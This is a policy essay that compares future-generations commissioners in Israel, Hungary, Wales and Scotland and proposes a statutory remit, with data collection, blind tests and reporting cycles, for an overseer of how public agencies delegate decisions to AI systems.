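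The Knesset's officials had to send Shoham every bill, and its committees had to send him the regulations they handled, apart from confidential ones. He chose those with "particular relevance for future generations" in any of a dozen fields, including technology, health and the economy. The committee's chair had to invite him to the debate and give him reasonable time to collect data and prepare an opinion. A summary of his opinion went to the full Knesset with the bill. The unofficial translation of the law in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), an archived copy of the commission's booklet, does not make clear whether the commissioner or the chair judged how much time was reasonable.

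Shoham could also demand documents from ministries, local authorities, state companies and any other body that the State Comptroller inspected. A minister could refuse only on grounds of national security, foreign relations or public safety. Unlike the Welsh commissioner, he did not have to open a formal review first. If the housing agency had been Israeli, he could have asked for its staff numbers every year.

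The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) calls the right to enough time perhaps the commission's most significant power. A government that needs a law by a certain date may change it rather than wait. This may be why the World Future Council, a campaigning organisation, thought the commission had an informal veto, as NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports. But Shoham wrote that a commissioner who delays a bill "risks drawing antagonism from all sides", so he used the power rarely and only behind the scenes.

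Shoham examined the environmental effects of free-trade agreements between the European Union and Mediterranean countries, and recommended asking the Union to assess them. He also sought a law to stop the Israeli government from entering into such agreements before it had assessed their effects on sustainability. An overseer of human agency might want a similar rule requiring an agency to test its caseworkers and its automated system before letting the system make decisions. Shoham was more directly involved in pensions, where wrong forecasts had left the funds in deficit. He sat on the steering committee that set up a new compulsory pension law.

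The commission stopped work in 2006, when Shoham's five-year term ended, and never had a second commissioner. The Knesset abolished the post in 2010, according to Bar-Ilan University. A paper by Teschner of the Knesset's research centre, cited by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, attributes the abolition to the cost and to members' feeling that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that the commission had not separated providing facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad".

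### Hungary's commissioner and the power to stop

Hungary's commissioner had a narrower field but more power within it. Védegylet, an environmental group whose name means "protect the future", lobbied for the post with strong support from President László Sólyom. Parliament created it in 2007 and elected the first commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, in May 2008. By December his office had about 40 people, according to a poster from the research project Converge.

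Fülöp was a parliamentary commissioner, or ombudsman, whose office was independent, like those of the general ombudsman and the commissioners for privacy and minority rights. He investigated complaints about the environment, could ask for official decisions that threatened serious damage to be suspended, and could take part in court cases about them. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development describes him as able to stop environmentally damaging measures. That puts him near the top of the ladder, although he had to act largely through authorities and judges. His powers would not have covered the housing agency's software, which does no obvious damage to the environment.

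*The Role of the Ombudsman*, from the office of Fülöp's successors (AJBH), describes his main approach. He held that the state had to maintain the institutions, laws and procedures needed to guarantee people's rights, and the ombudsman has called on it several times to fulfil this duty. An overseer could adapt his argument to AI. A right of appeal means little if an agency no longer employs anyone who can judge an appeal, so the state would have a duty to keep employing people who can.

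Hungary's parliament adopted a new constitution in 2011 and reorganised the ombudsmen in a separate act. From January 2012 the commissioner for future generations became a deputy to a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights and needed that commissioner's approval to use the post's powers, according to the journal Solutions. Fülöp had been halfway through a six-year term in 2010, according to another Solutions article.

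The deputy's post still exists. In 2017 parliament elected Gyula Bándi, an environmental lawyer, to it by 178 votes to 5 (Daily News Hungary, *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*). Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, finds that the office still influences environmental protection in Hungary. The government therefore kept an adviser on the future but removed the adviser's independence.

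### Whether their power caused their end

There is better evidence from Israel that a body's power shortened its life. Members of the Knesset objected to interference in their work, as Shoham had expected, although he seldom used his power to delay it. The people whose work he delayed also approved his budget and could decline to replace him.

But the commission had also lost its sponsors. All six Knesset members who proposed the law belonged to Shinui, a small secular party that later split and lost every seat in the March 2006 election. A commission with no power might have lapsed that year too, because none of its founders were left in the Knesset to defend it. Teschner's other reason, the cost, would apply equally to a weak body.

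In Hungary, the timing suggests a different cause. The government elected in 2010 had the two-thirds majority needed to replace the constitution, and it reorganised several kinds of independent supervisor. The Hungarian Parliament's *The State Audit Office* lists four parliamentary commissioners up to 2011 and one, with deputies, from 2012. The commissioner for minority rights also became a deputy, despite having no power to delay the building of a factory or road. The privacy commissioner lost his job before his term ended, and the European Commission took legal action against Hungary over his removal. The new constitution even requires the protection of water, farmland and forests for future generations. Fülöp's powers may have given ministers another reason to demote him, but they would probably have merged his office anyway.

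Weak bodies have closed too, including the Danish and Flemish technology boards and the US office, none of which could delay anything. Debisso and Szabó (2021) regard the Welsh commissioner and New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment as close relatives of the Hungarian model. Both still exist, and both have less power than Fülöp had, which fits the idea that strong powers put an office at risk. However, unlike Hungary, neither country rewrote its constitution in those years, which could also explain why their offices survived. Researchers have few cases to learn from. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) compares institutions in just six countries, including Israel and Hungary, and counts Scotland and Wales separately.

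Two cases can support at most a warning. If an overseer slows down the legislators who fund it, it needs supporters among them from more than one party.

### Why legislators keep such bodies weak

Few legislatures have tried a strong body, mainly because the people it would serve do not exist yet and so cannot vote, lobby or punish anyone. In *Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), edited by the philosophers Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries, the political scientist Michael MacKenzie lists this among the sources of short-sighted policy, along with three others. Voters prefer benefits that come soon, politicians face elections every few years, and powerful groups defend their present interests.

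Jonathan Boston, a New Zealand scholar of public policy, emphasises timing in *Governing for the Future* (2016). Preventing a distant harm usually means asking today's voters to make sacrifices that will benefit others, and the ministers who ask will have left office before anyone can thank them. Álvaro Nadal, who once ran the Spanish government's budget office, was unusually frank in defending cuts to research on the grounds that it was not profitable in the short term.

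A government that founds an overseer faces the same problem. It gets critical reports and awkward questions straight away, while the public benefits years later, perhaps under another party. A legislature that sympathises with the aim is therefore likely to found a body that can only advise. The European Commission's strategy on fairness between generations, published in March 2026, follows this pattern. The Good Lobby (2026) notes that it relies on dialogue and exchanges of good practice and lacks enforceable measures.

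Governments do sometimes limit their own power. Many have let independent central banks set interest rates and constitutional courts strike down laws. But ministers benefit from a central bank's independence while they are still in office, because lenders charge a government more if they expect inflation. Lenders don't charge more when a housing ministry loses its caseworkers, so ministers have no similar incentive to limit their own power there.

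In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), Tyler John and William MacAskill propose research institutions inside government, assessments of how laws would affect future generations, citizens' assemblies with a duty to consider future people, and a legislative chamber that represents them. They write as longtermists, who hold that improving the far future matters enormously because so many people may live in it.

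These proposals range from providing information to sharing in lawmaking, and the stronger the power, the harder it is to obtain. Members of parliament would have to vote for a new chamber that could obstruct them. A research institution is much easier to obtain, but governments can ignore it as easily as Congress ignored its technology office. John and MacAskill could reply that weak reforms might lead to stronger ones, since assessments would produce evidence and assemblies might win public trust. Wales offers some support for this, as its committee has proposed stronger accountability after ten years of advice. But that is slow for a risk that could do its damage in a housing agency in four years.

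### The objection to an unelected guardian

Some people would oppose a strong guardian even if legislators were willing to create one. In a democracy each citizen has an equal say, and an official who can block a law on behalf of future people has far more. Voters cannot remove the official, and future people cannot correct the official's mistaken claims about what they want. The Knesset member who objected to moral judgements from an outsider made roughly this point.

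*The Four-Branches Model of Government* (Tremmel, 2021) proposes a compromise in which offices for future generations could initiate legislation but not delay or prevent it, so that elected members always take the final decision. The Israeli commission had the power to delay bills and also claimed a right to initiate them. An overseer with only the powers Tremmel proposes would lose little legitimacy. Those powers would suit a problem that many agencies share, since the overseer could, for example, propose a law requiring yearly blind samples. But a parliament that likes the savings could vote the bill down, and the housing agency would go on losing staff while members debated it.

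Future people's wishes are harder to know, and Tremmel treats our ignorance of them as one of three main objections to such offices. Fodor's master's thesis, *Institutional representation of future generations* (2013), drew on interviews with the Israeli, Hungarian, Welsh and New Zealand bodies and found that none of them used a precise definition of future generations. In practice they protected the natural systems that living people depend on, and they judged their success largely by whether people alive at the time appreciated their work. A critic could conclude that such a commissioner is another lobbyist for present-day causes, paid with public money.

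But a guardian does not need to know much about future people to protect them from some harms. Fodor cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. Nobody needs to know who the child is, or what the child likes, to see that leaving the glass was wrong. Protecting clean water does not require such knowledge either. The guardian's task becomes difficult when decent people disagree about a choice, such as whether a faster service is worth less contact with officials.

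The political theorist Dennis Thompson suggests a way to avoid guessing what future people will want. In *Representing Future Generations* (2010), he calls democracy's bias towards the living "presentism" and argues that present citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process, with a duty to leave later citizens as much control over collective decisions as they have themselves. Such a trustee protects people's ability to choose and leaves the choices to them. This is very close to the definition of human agency, and it gives an overseer of AI a better claim to legitimacy than guarding future tastes would.

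Thompson's principle is difficult to apply because nearly every decision limits later ones. A council that sells a school leaves its successors without the school, and a trustee who objected to every such loss would end up governing the council. The principle is more useful if it covers only decisions that weaken the council's ability to decide. Closing one of several housing offices would not count, but letting the last person who can judge an application leave might. The trustee would still need discretion to judge which decisions qualify, and living voters may reasonably object if the trustee uses it to stop a service they like.

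Some citizens may accept limits on their own choices. In a Bar-Ilan University study of climate decisions, participants who played the first generation showed significant support for a costly binding mechanism, apparently because they did not trust the second generation to act unselfishly. These supporters chose to bind others along with themselves in an experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a real official who delayed a popular programme.

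### Scotland decides against a commissioner

Scotland recently had to decide whether even a weak guardian was worth having. The Scottish National Party (SNP) government promised a bill on well-being and sustainable development in 2021, according to *Wellbeing & sustainable development* by Scotland's International Development Alliance. The government consulted on a bill in December 2023 and then chose to reform the National Performance Framework, its set of national goals and indicators. Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill in March 2025.

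The bill would have required public bodies to have "due regard" for well-being and sustainable development and created a Future Generations Commissioner to guide and investigate them. The commissioner could have summoned witnesses and demanded documents but could not have imposed sanctions. The bill's definition of well-being began with "personal dignity, including respect for their choices and beliefs", which is closer to human agency than any of the seven Welsh goals. Some respondents to the consultation on the bill cited the growing use of AI as a reason for stronger long-term duties.

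Boyack's timing was poor because members had become worried about how many commissioners they were creating. In September 2025 the parliament agreed not to add new ones whose job was mainly advocacy. A review committee had also recommended creating a new body only if it was a last resort, filled a gap that nobody else covered, dealt with a permanent problem and needed real independence from government.

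In its *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (19 December 2025), the Scottish Parliament's social justice committee supported the bill's aims and thought it made "a strong case" for a commissioner. But the committee found that creating the post was not a last resort and that it would overlap with existing bodies, which was why the children's commissioner had opposed it. A majority concluded that the bill should go no further, while a minority saw a strong argument for continuing.

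Witnesses disagreed about whether the commissioner would be too weak or too strong. Environmental lawyers pointed out that the post had no formal sanctions, and warned that a public body might satisfy its duty with "a note in a meeting minute". The minister, Richard Lochhead, worried about wide-ranging investigations and the cost of answering them. A paper for four charities compared six models and found that a commissioner would have the greatest impact but cost the most. It estimated that extending the work of Audit Scotland, the public auditor, would cost £200,000 to £250,000 a year, while the bill's estimate for a commissioner was £676,000 to £1.75 million. Audit Scotland did not endorse the paper's estimate and warned that extra duties without extra money could dilute its existing audits.

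Members rejected the bill on 22 January 2026 by 91 votes to 25, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026). Pickering reported in *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill* that Boyack said the SNP had voted down something it had promised in its manifesto. She hoped the government elected that spring would take up the idea again.

The vote is evidence against the assumption that a body can win acceptance by being weak. Members talked more about duplication and cost than about power, and they would have made the same complaints about a commissioner who could delay or veto decisions. A new overseer of human agency would also struggle to pass the four tests. The problem is plainly long-lasting and the overseer would need independence, but the tests also require clear evidence of a gap, and nobody yet measures how many decisions agencies delegate. Members would also ask why the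 auditor could not do the job. Governments have a practical reason to start by extending an existing body's remit, because doing so avoids most of these objections.

### Overseeing a government that gains from delegating

A government that delegates decisions to AI has a motive to keep its overseer weak, whereas in the standard theory governments neglect the future because present business crowds it out. The housing agency's savings pay for other promises, and a minister may like a system that applies a policy exactly and without objection. This motive grows as lost expertise becomes more expensive to rebuild, so a legislature would find it easier to grant strong powers before agencies come to depend on their systems.

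Unlike the unborn, the people who lose influence are also alive. Housing applicants and caseworkers can vote, protest, join a union and tell an overseer what they want. An overseer can ask applicants whether they would accept a refusal that no person had read, and applicants can publicly contradict an overseer who misrepresents them. This makes the objection from ignorance much weaker and the objection to speaking for others somewhat weaker.

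However, living citizens can speak for themselves, so they have less need of a guardian than future generations do. Voters who dislike automated refusals can elect a party that promises to end them. If most voters like the quick decisions that software makes, an official who blocks it overrules them and can hardly claim to be defending their agency.

One reason not to rely on elections alone is that few voters will notice how many caseworkers an agency has lost. This justifies publishing the figures and requiring a reply, but not a veto, because voters can then make up their own minds. The case for stronger powers depends on Kulveit and colleagues' claim that votes will count for less as governments come to need their citizens less. If that is right, elections will become a less reliable check. But this is the least tested part of their argument, so a legislature should be slow to give an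 official permanent power based on it.

Later generations still matter when a step is hard to undo. They would inherit an agency where nobody had ever decided a case, without having had a vote on the step that led to it. Thompson's idea of trusteeship fits such steps well, and a short delay is the mildest power that could protect later generations' ability to choose differently.

A duty on agencies to reply is worth having in every case, along with a right for the overseer to go to court if an agency refuses to answer or withholds its records. A power to delay is worth adding if each delay lasts only a few months, applies only to steps that are hard to reverse, and ends early if the legislature votes to lift it. Elected members would then have the final say, which should address much of Tremmel's concern. These delays would also mostly affect administrators, whereas Shoham's held up members'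 own bills. In a parliamentary system, though, the government's majority would often side with its ministers and lift the delay.

At the housing agency, three months in the third year would be enough to run the blind sample. If the system did badly, the minister could still let it decide, but would have to do so in public, knowing the result, while the agency still had caseworkers it could keep.

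## Writing the remit and checking that it works

None of the four candidates passes all five tests. The European offices differ so much that their column names the exceptions.

| Test | Welsh commissioner | Finnish committee | Former US office | Europe's offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Pass | Pass | Pass | In part (Rathenau Instituut passes) |
| Reach | In part | In part | Pass | Fail (France's OPECST passes) |
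| Information | In part | In part | In part | Fail (OPECST in part) |
| Reply | In part | In part | Fail | Fail (Rathenau Instituut in part) |
| Durability | In part | Pass | Fail | In part (OPECST passes) |

Counting the tests each body passes would be misleading. The Finnish committee and the former US office each pass two, but only the committee still exists. None of the bodies fully passes the information test or the reply test, which matter most when human agency is lost slowly and across many offices. A legislature that gave any of them the job of overseeing human agency would have to write the missing powers into law.

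### A model remit

The clauses below could found a new body or amend the law of an existing one.

| Choice | Model clause | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The overseer watches whether staff of public bodies can make and reverse decisions without an AI system, and whether the people affected can have a person reconsider them. | A judge found a central Welsh duty deliberately vague. |
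| Whom to question | It may question any public body, the ministry that funds it, and any company whose AI system takes part in its decisions. | Dutch researchers could not get internal data from online platforms. |
| Data | Every public body counts these decisions each quarter, and tests its staff and its system each year. | The Welsh commissioner can demand information only during a review. |
| Reply | Within three months a named official gives a date for action or refuses with reasons. | Welsh ministers accepted 12 recommendations only "in principle". |
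| Appointment and money | The legislature appoints the head for seven years by a two-thirds vote and sets the budget six years ahead. A deputy fills any vacancy. | Israel never appointed a second commissioner, and Welsh ministers control their commissioner's budget. |
| Closure | Only a separate law can close the overseer, after a public evaluation, and a public archive keeps its records. | Congress closed its office through a spending bill. |

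### Defining what to measure

Human agency in the full sense is too broad for a statute. No public body could report on it, and a council could claim to respect it by adding a sentence to its annual plan. The model clause ties the ability to make, contest and reverse decisions to tests that a public body can run. Staff can still make decisions if they cope when the body switches the AI system off. Applicants can contest a decision if someone with the skill and time reads their appeal. Staff can reverse decisions if they notice mistakes that the body deliberately puts in their queue.

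The law also has to define when an AI system "takes part" in a decision. A system should count if it makes the decision, recommends it, ranks the people waiting for it, or chooses or summarises what the official reads. A definition limited to final decisions would have left out the housing-aid agency for its first two years, and would leave out the Austrian tax officials whose software picks the cases they inspect.

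Narrowing the subject leaves banks and newspapers outside the clause, although much of the argument about gradual disempowerment concerns the economy and culture. The overseer could study these organisations, but it would have no figures of its own.

American surveys show how much the wording of a measure matters, because a minister could truthfully quote very different figures for AI adoption. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18 percent of firms in Census Bureau data had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while 41 percent of people in another survey used generative AI for work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms were using AI. Figures can differ even within one survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*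 (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, or 32 percent if larger employers count for more.

Officials can also change the question partway through a series. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Among companies with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12 percent in September 2025 to around 30 percent the following February, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Most of that increase probably came from the new question. In October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

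The second change seems harmless so far. The share of all firms was 24.6 percent just before it and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two surveys. But a government that can rename what an overseer measures can also make the measurements unreliable. The remit should fix the questions in law, and an overseer that needs to alter one should ask both the old and new versions for a year.

### Questions, data and replies

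A recent investigation at Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn about an AI company when their access depends on its consent. Four researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Such access depends on company policy and gives investigators far less independence than bank examiners have, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

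METR secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. An overseer should have that right too, and should itself decide what to withhold. This would protect commercial secrets without letting the supplier choose which evidence the public sees.

The simplest way to reach a supplier is through its contracts, by requiring public bodies to buy AI systems on terms that give the overseer access to the logs. A legislature that cannot regulate AI developers, as the Senedd probably cannot, may still be able to set the terms on which its own public bodies buy. A large supplier might refuse to change its contract for one small council, so councils would do better to buy together.

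Every quarter, the housing agency would report how many decisions it had made, how many involved a system and in what way, how many files a person had read in full, how many outcomes staff had changed, and how many employees could decide a case unaided. Once a year it would run the blind sample and plant the mistakes. Before the system arrived, caseworkers decided about two applications a day. At that pace, a sample of 400 would take one caseworker 200 working days. This would have been a small share of the time of 100 caseworkers, but it would take up nearly a tenth of the time of 10. Some of that time would be well spent anyway, because deciding cases unaided maintains the skill.

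The law should punish an agency for skipping a test of whether its staff catch planted mistakes, but never for doing badly in one. Otherwise managers would plant only obvious mistakes.

Three months is a realistic deadline for a reply, since Welsh ministers took about that long to answer 46 recommendations in 2025. The content of replies matters as much as their timing. According to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, when the Auditor General for Wales recommended changes to reporting under the Act, the government also accepted these "in principle", saying that the assessment process "needs to be reviewed and possibly amended". Under the model clause, this reply would count as a refusal because it gives no date. The overseer would return after a year and publish what had changed.

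Witnesses offered the committee two alternatives to court when a body fails to comply. The commissioner could refer the body to an independent process led by an ombudsman, or could issue directives. The ombudsman would probably be cheaper than a judge and would suit cases where a body has not replied or has not supplied figures. A power to issue directives would turn the overseer into a regulator and raise the same objections as a veto.

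### Appointment, money and closure

The two-thirds vote stops a government from choosing its own critic, but it also lets a minority block every candidate, so the clause has a deputy take over automatically. Funding is harder to protect. The Senedd committee points out that the Auditor General, unlike the commissioner, does not depend on the Welsh Government for money, which is a reason to give auditors part of the job.

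The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology proposes a Tech FUTURES Act for the technology assessment unit at Congress's audit office. The draft would usefully let the unit hire specialists in automation and in how people work with machines. But the unit's main duties would apply only "to the extent possible through appropriated funding", so a budget cut would lawfully shrink them. The clause authorising the money also cites the wrong subsection for its end date, (h) instead of (j).

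The draft's ten-year renewal requirement would also suit an overseer of human agency badly, because a legislature that likes the savings from automation could end the body by doing nothing. The evaluation before renewal should still take place, but the body should continue unless the legislature votes to end it.

Agencies should keep collecting data even if the overseer runs out of money. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* reports that the survey of firms collected no data from 1 October to 13 November 2025 because of the government shutdown. A survey that runs every two weeks can recover from such a gap. But if an annual test of caseworkers missed the year in which most of them left, nobody could reconstruct the result.

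No clause can bind a later legislature completely. A new majority could repeal the whole remit or replace the constitution, as Hungary's did. Requiring a separate law and a prior evaluation only makes closure slower and more embarrassing, but that would have helped the American office.

### How often to report

METR tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a person would take. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated that this task horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 15 times over the five-year cycle that Welsh reports have followed and 12 times over the new four-year cycle. Twelve doublings would lengthen a one-hour horizon to 4,096 hours, or about two working years.

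METR published the newest estimate, a shorter doubling time, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at about 3.6 months, relying on a report in The Information. At that rate, a four-year cycle would span more than 13 doublings and a five-year cycle nearly 17.

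A legislature should not set its calendar by these figures alone, because they come from test tasks with checkable answers, and real work is messier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of only about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Forecasts based on test scores give task lengths more than thirty times as long, and he finds that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does report rapid progress, with the company's agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rising from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. But the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for certain systems.

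More importantly, the task horizon does not measure delegation. An agency may leave a capable system unused, or hand decisions to a poor one. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that the Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 percent in the eight months to August 2026, and reached 24.6 percent in early October. The share had been 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025, so it grew by about two fifths over a period in which a horizon that doubled every four months would have grown about sixfold. Even so, if firms keep adopting AI at the same pace, more than half would be using it by the end of a four-year cycle that began with a quarter.

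Adoption figures can overstate how much work is delegated to AI, or fail to show that delegation has grown. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The housing agency, however, would tell a surveyor in both its first and fourth years that it used AI, even though 90 caseworkers left in between.

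The reporting cycle should therefore follow the steps by which an agency hands over decisions. The housing agency took roughly one such step a year, so a report every four or five years could miss all of them. A quarterly count would show each step soon after it happened, and a quarter is shorter than one doubling time even on the newest estimate. The yearly tests would take longer to run but would still detect a decline in skill before it was complete. The overseer could then publish a full report every two years, with one appearing about a year before each election.

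Frequent counting is feasible. The American survey contacts about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and takes roughly nine minutes to answer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). An overseer in Wales would need to ask only 55 public bodies. Its questions would be harder, but software could collect many of the answers.

The overseer should also ask each agency which decisions it expects a system to take part in six months later. In late 2025 just over 20 percent of American firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent reported doing so by then, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper. In 2023, when the technology was newer, firms had expected much faster growth than occurred. Some early warnings would therefore be false alarms, but the agency would only have to explain those, whereas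 it may lose its caseworkers if a warning is missed. The paper also found that firms' reasons for adopting AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. The overseer should therefore record an agency's assurance that a system will only assist staff, but should not rely on it.

### One overseer or several

A single body would keep one set of figures, and the legislature would know whom to blame for missing a decline. But it would be easier to close, and it would need skills that rarely occur together, from running blind trials to questioning a minister in public.

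The alternative is to divide the work among four bodies. An assessment office would design the count and the tests and publish the results, because its analysts know how to compare many agencies. A committee of members of parliament would hold hearings with agency heads, ministers and suppliers. A commissioner would review particular agencies and demand replies, and an auditor would check that the reported figures were true. If one body lost its funding, the others could carry on.

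Wales already divides part of this work between its commissioner and Audit Wales. The School of International Futures, which works on long-term policy, told the Senedd committee that Wales had balanced support and scrutiny successfully, and that most attempts abroad had not done as well. However, the arrangement depends on goodwill.

The greater danger is that each of the four bodies could assume another was watching, as ministries do now. The law should therefore make the assessment office responsible for the figures and specify which results require the other bodies to act. For example, the committee might have to hold a hearing within two months if more than half of decisions had not been read by a person, or if caseworkers caught a quarter fewer planted mistakes than the year before.

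Suppose the housing agency's caseworkers leave at a steady rate, from 100 at the start to 10 at the end of the fourth year. The system begins to decide applications at the start of the third year, and this shows up in the quarterly count three months later. The committee holds its hearing in the fifth month, the commissioner's review takes six months, and the agency replies three months after that. The reply comes 14 months after the system began deciding applications, when about 29 caseworkers remain. If the same process had started with six months' advance notice, the reply would have come nine months earlier, when about 45 remained. Either number would be enough to train others, though 29 would leave little room for delay.

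A small legislature may have only two of the four bodies. It would do best to combine the office's work with the auditor's, since both collect figures, and leave the hearings to members. A commissioner who both gave advice and checked the figures would sometimes have to criticise agencies for following that advice.

### The case against a new mandate

The most practical objection is that the Welsh and Finnish bodies are already small and have few resources. A new duty without new funding would take staff away from climate or health, or produce figures that nobody examined. The model remit puts most of the cost on the agencies, which would pay for their own tests. They would reasonably reply that a tenth of their remaining caseworkers' time is a lot to use for checking a system that seems to work.

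Duplication is easier to reduce. Welsh public bodies already report under several laws with different timetables, and the Senedd committee wants ministers to identify by June 2027 which of these requirements they could harmonise. Each body could add its count of automated decisions to a report it already writes, and an auditor could examine the count during a visit that would happen anyway.

A sceptic could also say that the problem is still too small to justify these measures. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to cut employment at their firms by only 0.7 percent over the next three years. They may be right, and public bodies may move more slowly than firms. In that case, the quarterly count would cost little and be reassuring, and its first figures would serve as a baseline if things changed. Few of the other measures would be worth their cost in an agency where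 no AI system takes part in decisions, so the yearly tests should apply only to agencies where one does.

The most serious objection is that oversight might calm the public without protecting anyone. The housing agency could truthfully announce that a person opens every file and that an official overseer publishes the figures. Ministers could cite the overseer's existence whenever anyone complained, as the Welsh Government cited its AI advisory group. More funding would not remove this risk, because a better-funded overseer would reassure the public even more.

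A legislature persuaded by these objections could start with the data clause alone. Auditors, journalists and opposition members could use the figures without a new institution, and the figures would show whether the problem justified creating one. The clause would also be much easier to pass in a parliament, like Scotland's, that has grown wary of new commissioners, but nobody would have to explain a bad result.

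### Checks after one, three and five years

The Welsh Local Government Association told the Senedd committee that the Welsh Act "contains no obvious tools to test whether policy decisions" advance its goals. A new remit should include such tools from the start and set dates on which the legislature must use them.

| Year | What should have happened | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One | Nine in ten public bodies have supplied figures on the same definitions. Agencies where systems take part in decisions have run their first tests. | Bodies send ethics policies instead of numbers. The post is vacant. |
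| Three | Agencies have repeated the tests by the same method. Most recommendations have a date, and the overseer has checked whether agencies acted. | Replies of "accept in principle". Indicators that no budget, audit or hearing has used. Every agency passes every test. |
| Five | Outsiders have evaluated the overseer. Five years of figures show whether staff can still decide without the system. | Studies that nobody has repeated. New officials who cannot explain how their predecessors got the first figures. |

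The planted mistakes give the clearest numbers for the third year. The housing agency's staff caught 80 percent of the system's mistakes at the start, so if they had stayed alert, they should catch about 40 of 50 planted ones, even if the system had improved. If they had stopped checking, they would catch three or four. Even a fall from 40 to 30 would be too large to attribute comfortably to chance, and the agency should have to explain it.

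To find out whether the overseer made a difference, the legislature should plan the comparison before the work begins. Wales was still working out how to evaluate its Act after ten years, and by then it had no public bodies outside the Act to compare with those inside. All agencies could start counting in the first year. The legislature could then randomly choose half to face reviews and hearings at once, while the other half waited until the fourth year. With 55 bodies, the comparison would detect only large differences, and an agency in serious trouble would need a review without waiting, but the results would still be better evidence than the overseer's own list of successes.

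By the third year, the legislature should be able to name at least one agency that changed its staffing or software because of a test. If it cannot, it should first ask whether the agencies had anything to correct. If the figures show skills declining and the agencies' replies remain vague, it should either add a power to delay to the remit or move the job to the auditor.

In the fifth year, the evaluators should repeat part of the first year's work. Each agency could keep 100 files from its first blind sample, with the experienced staff's answers, and give the same files to the caseworkers it has then. If too few caseworkers remain to read 100 files, the agency can stop the test, because the shortage already shows that it has lost capacity to judge cases itself.
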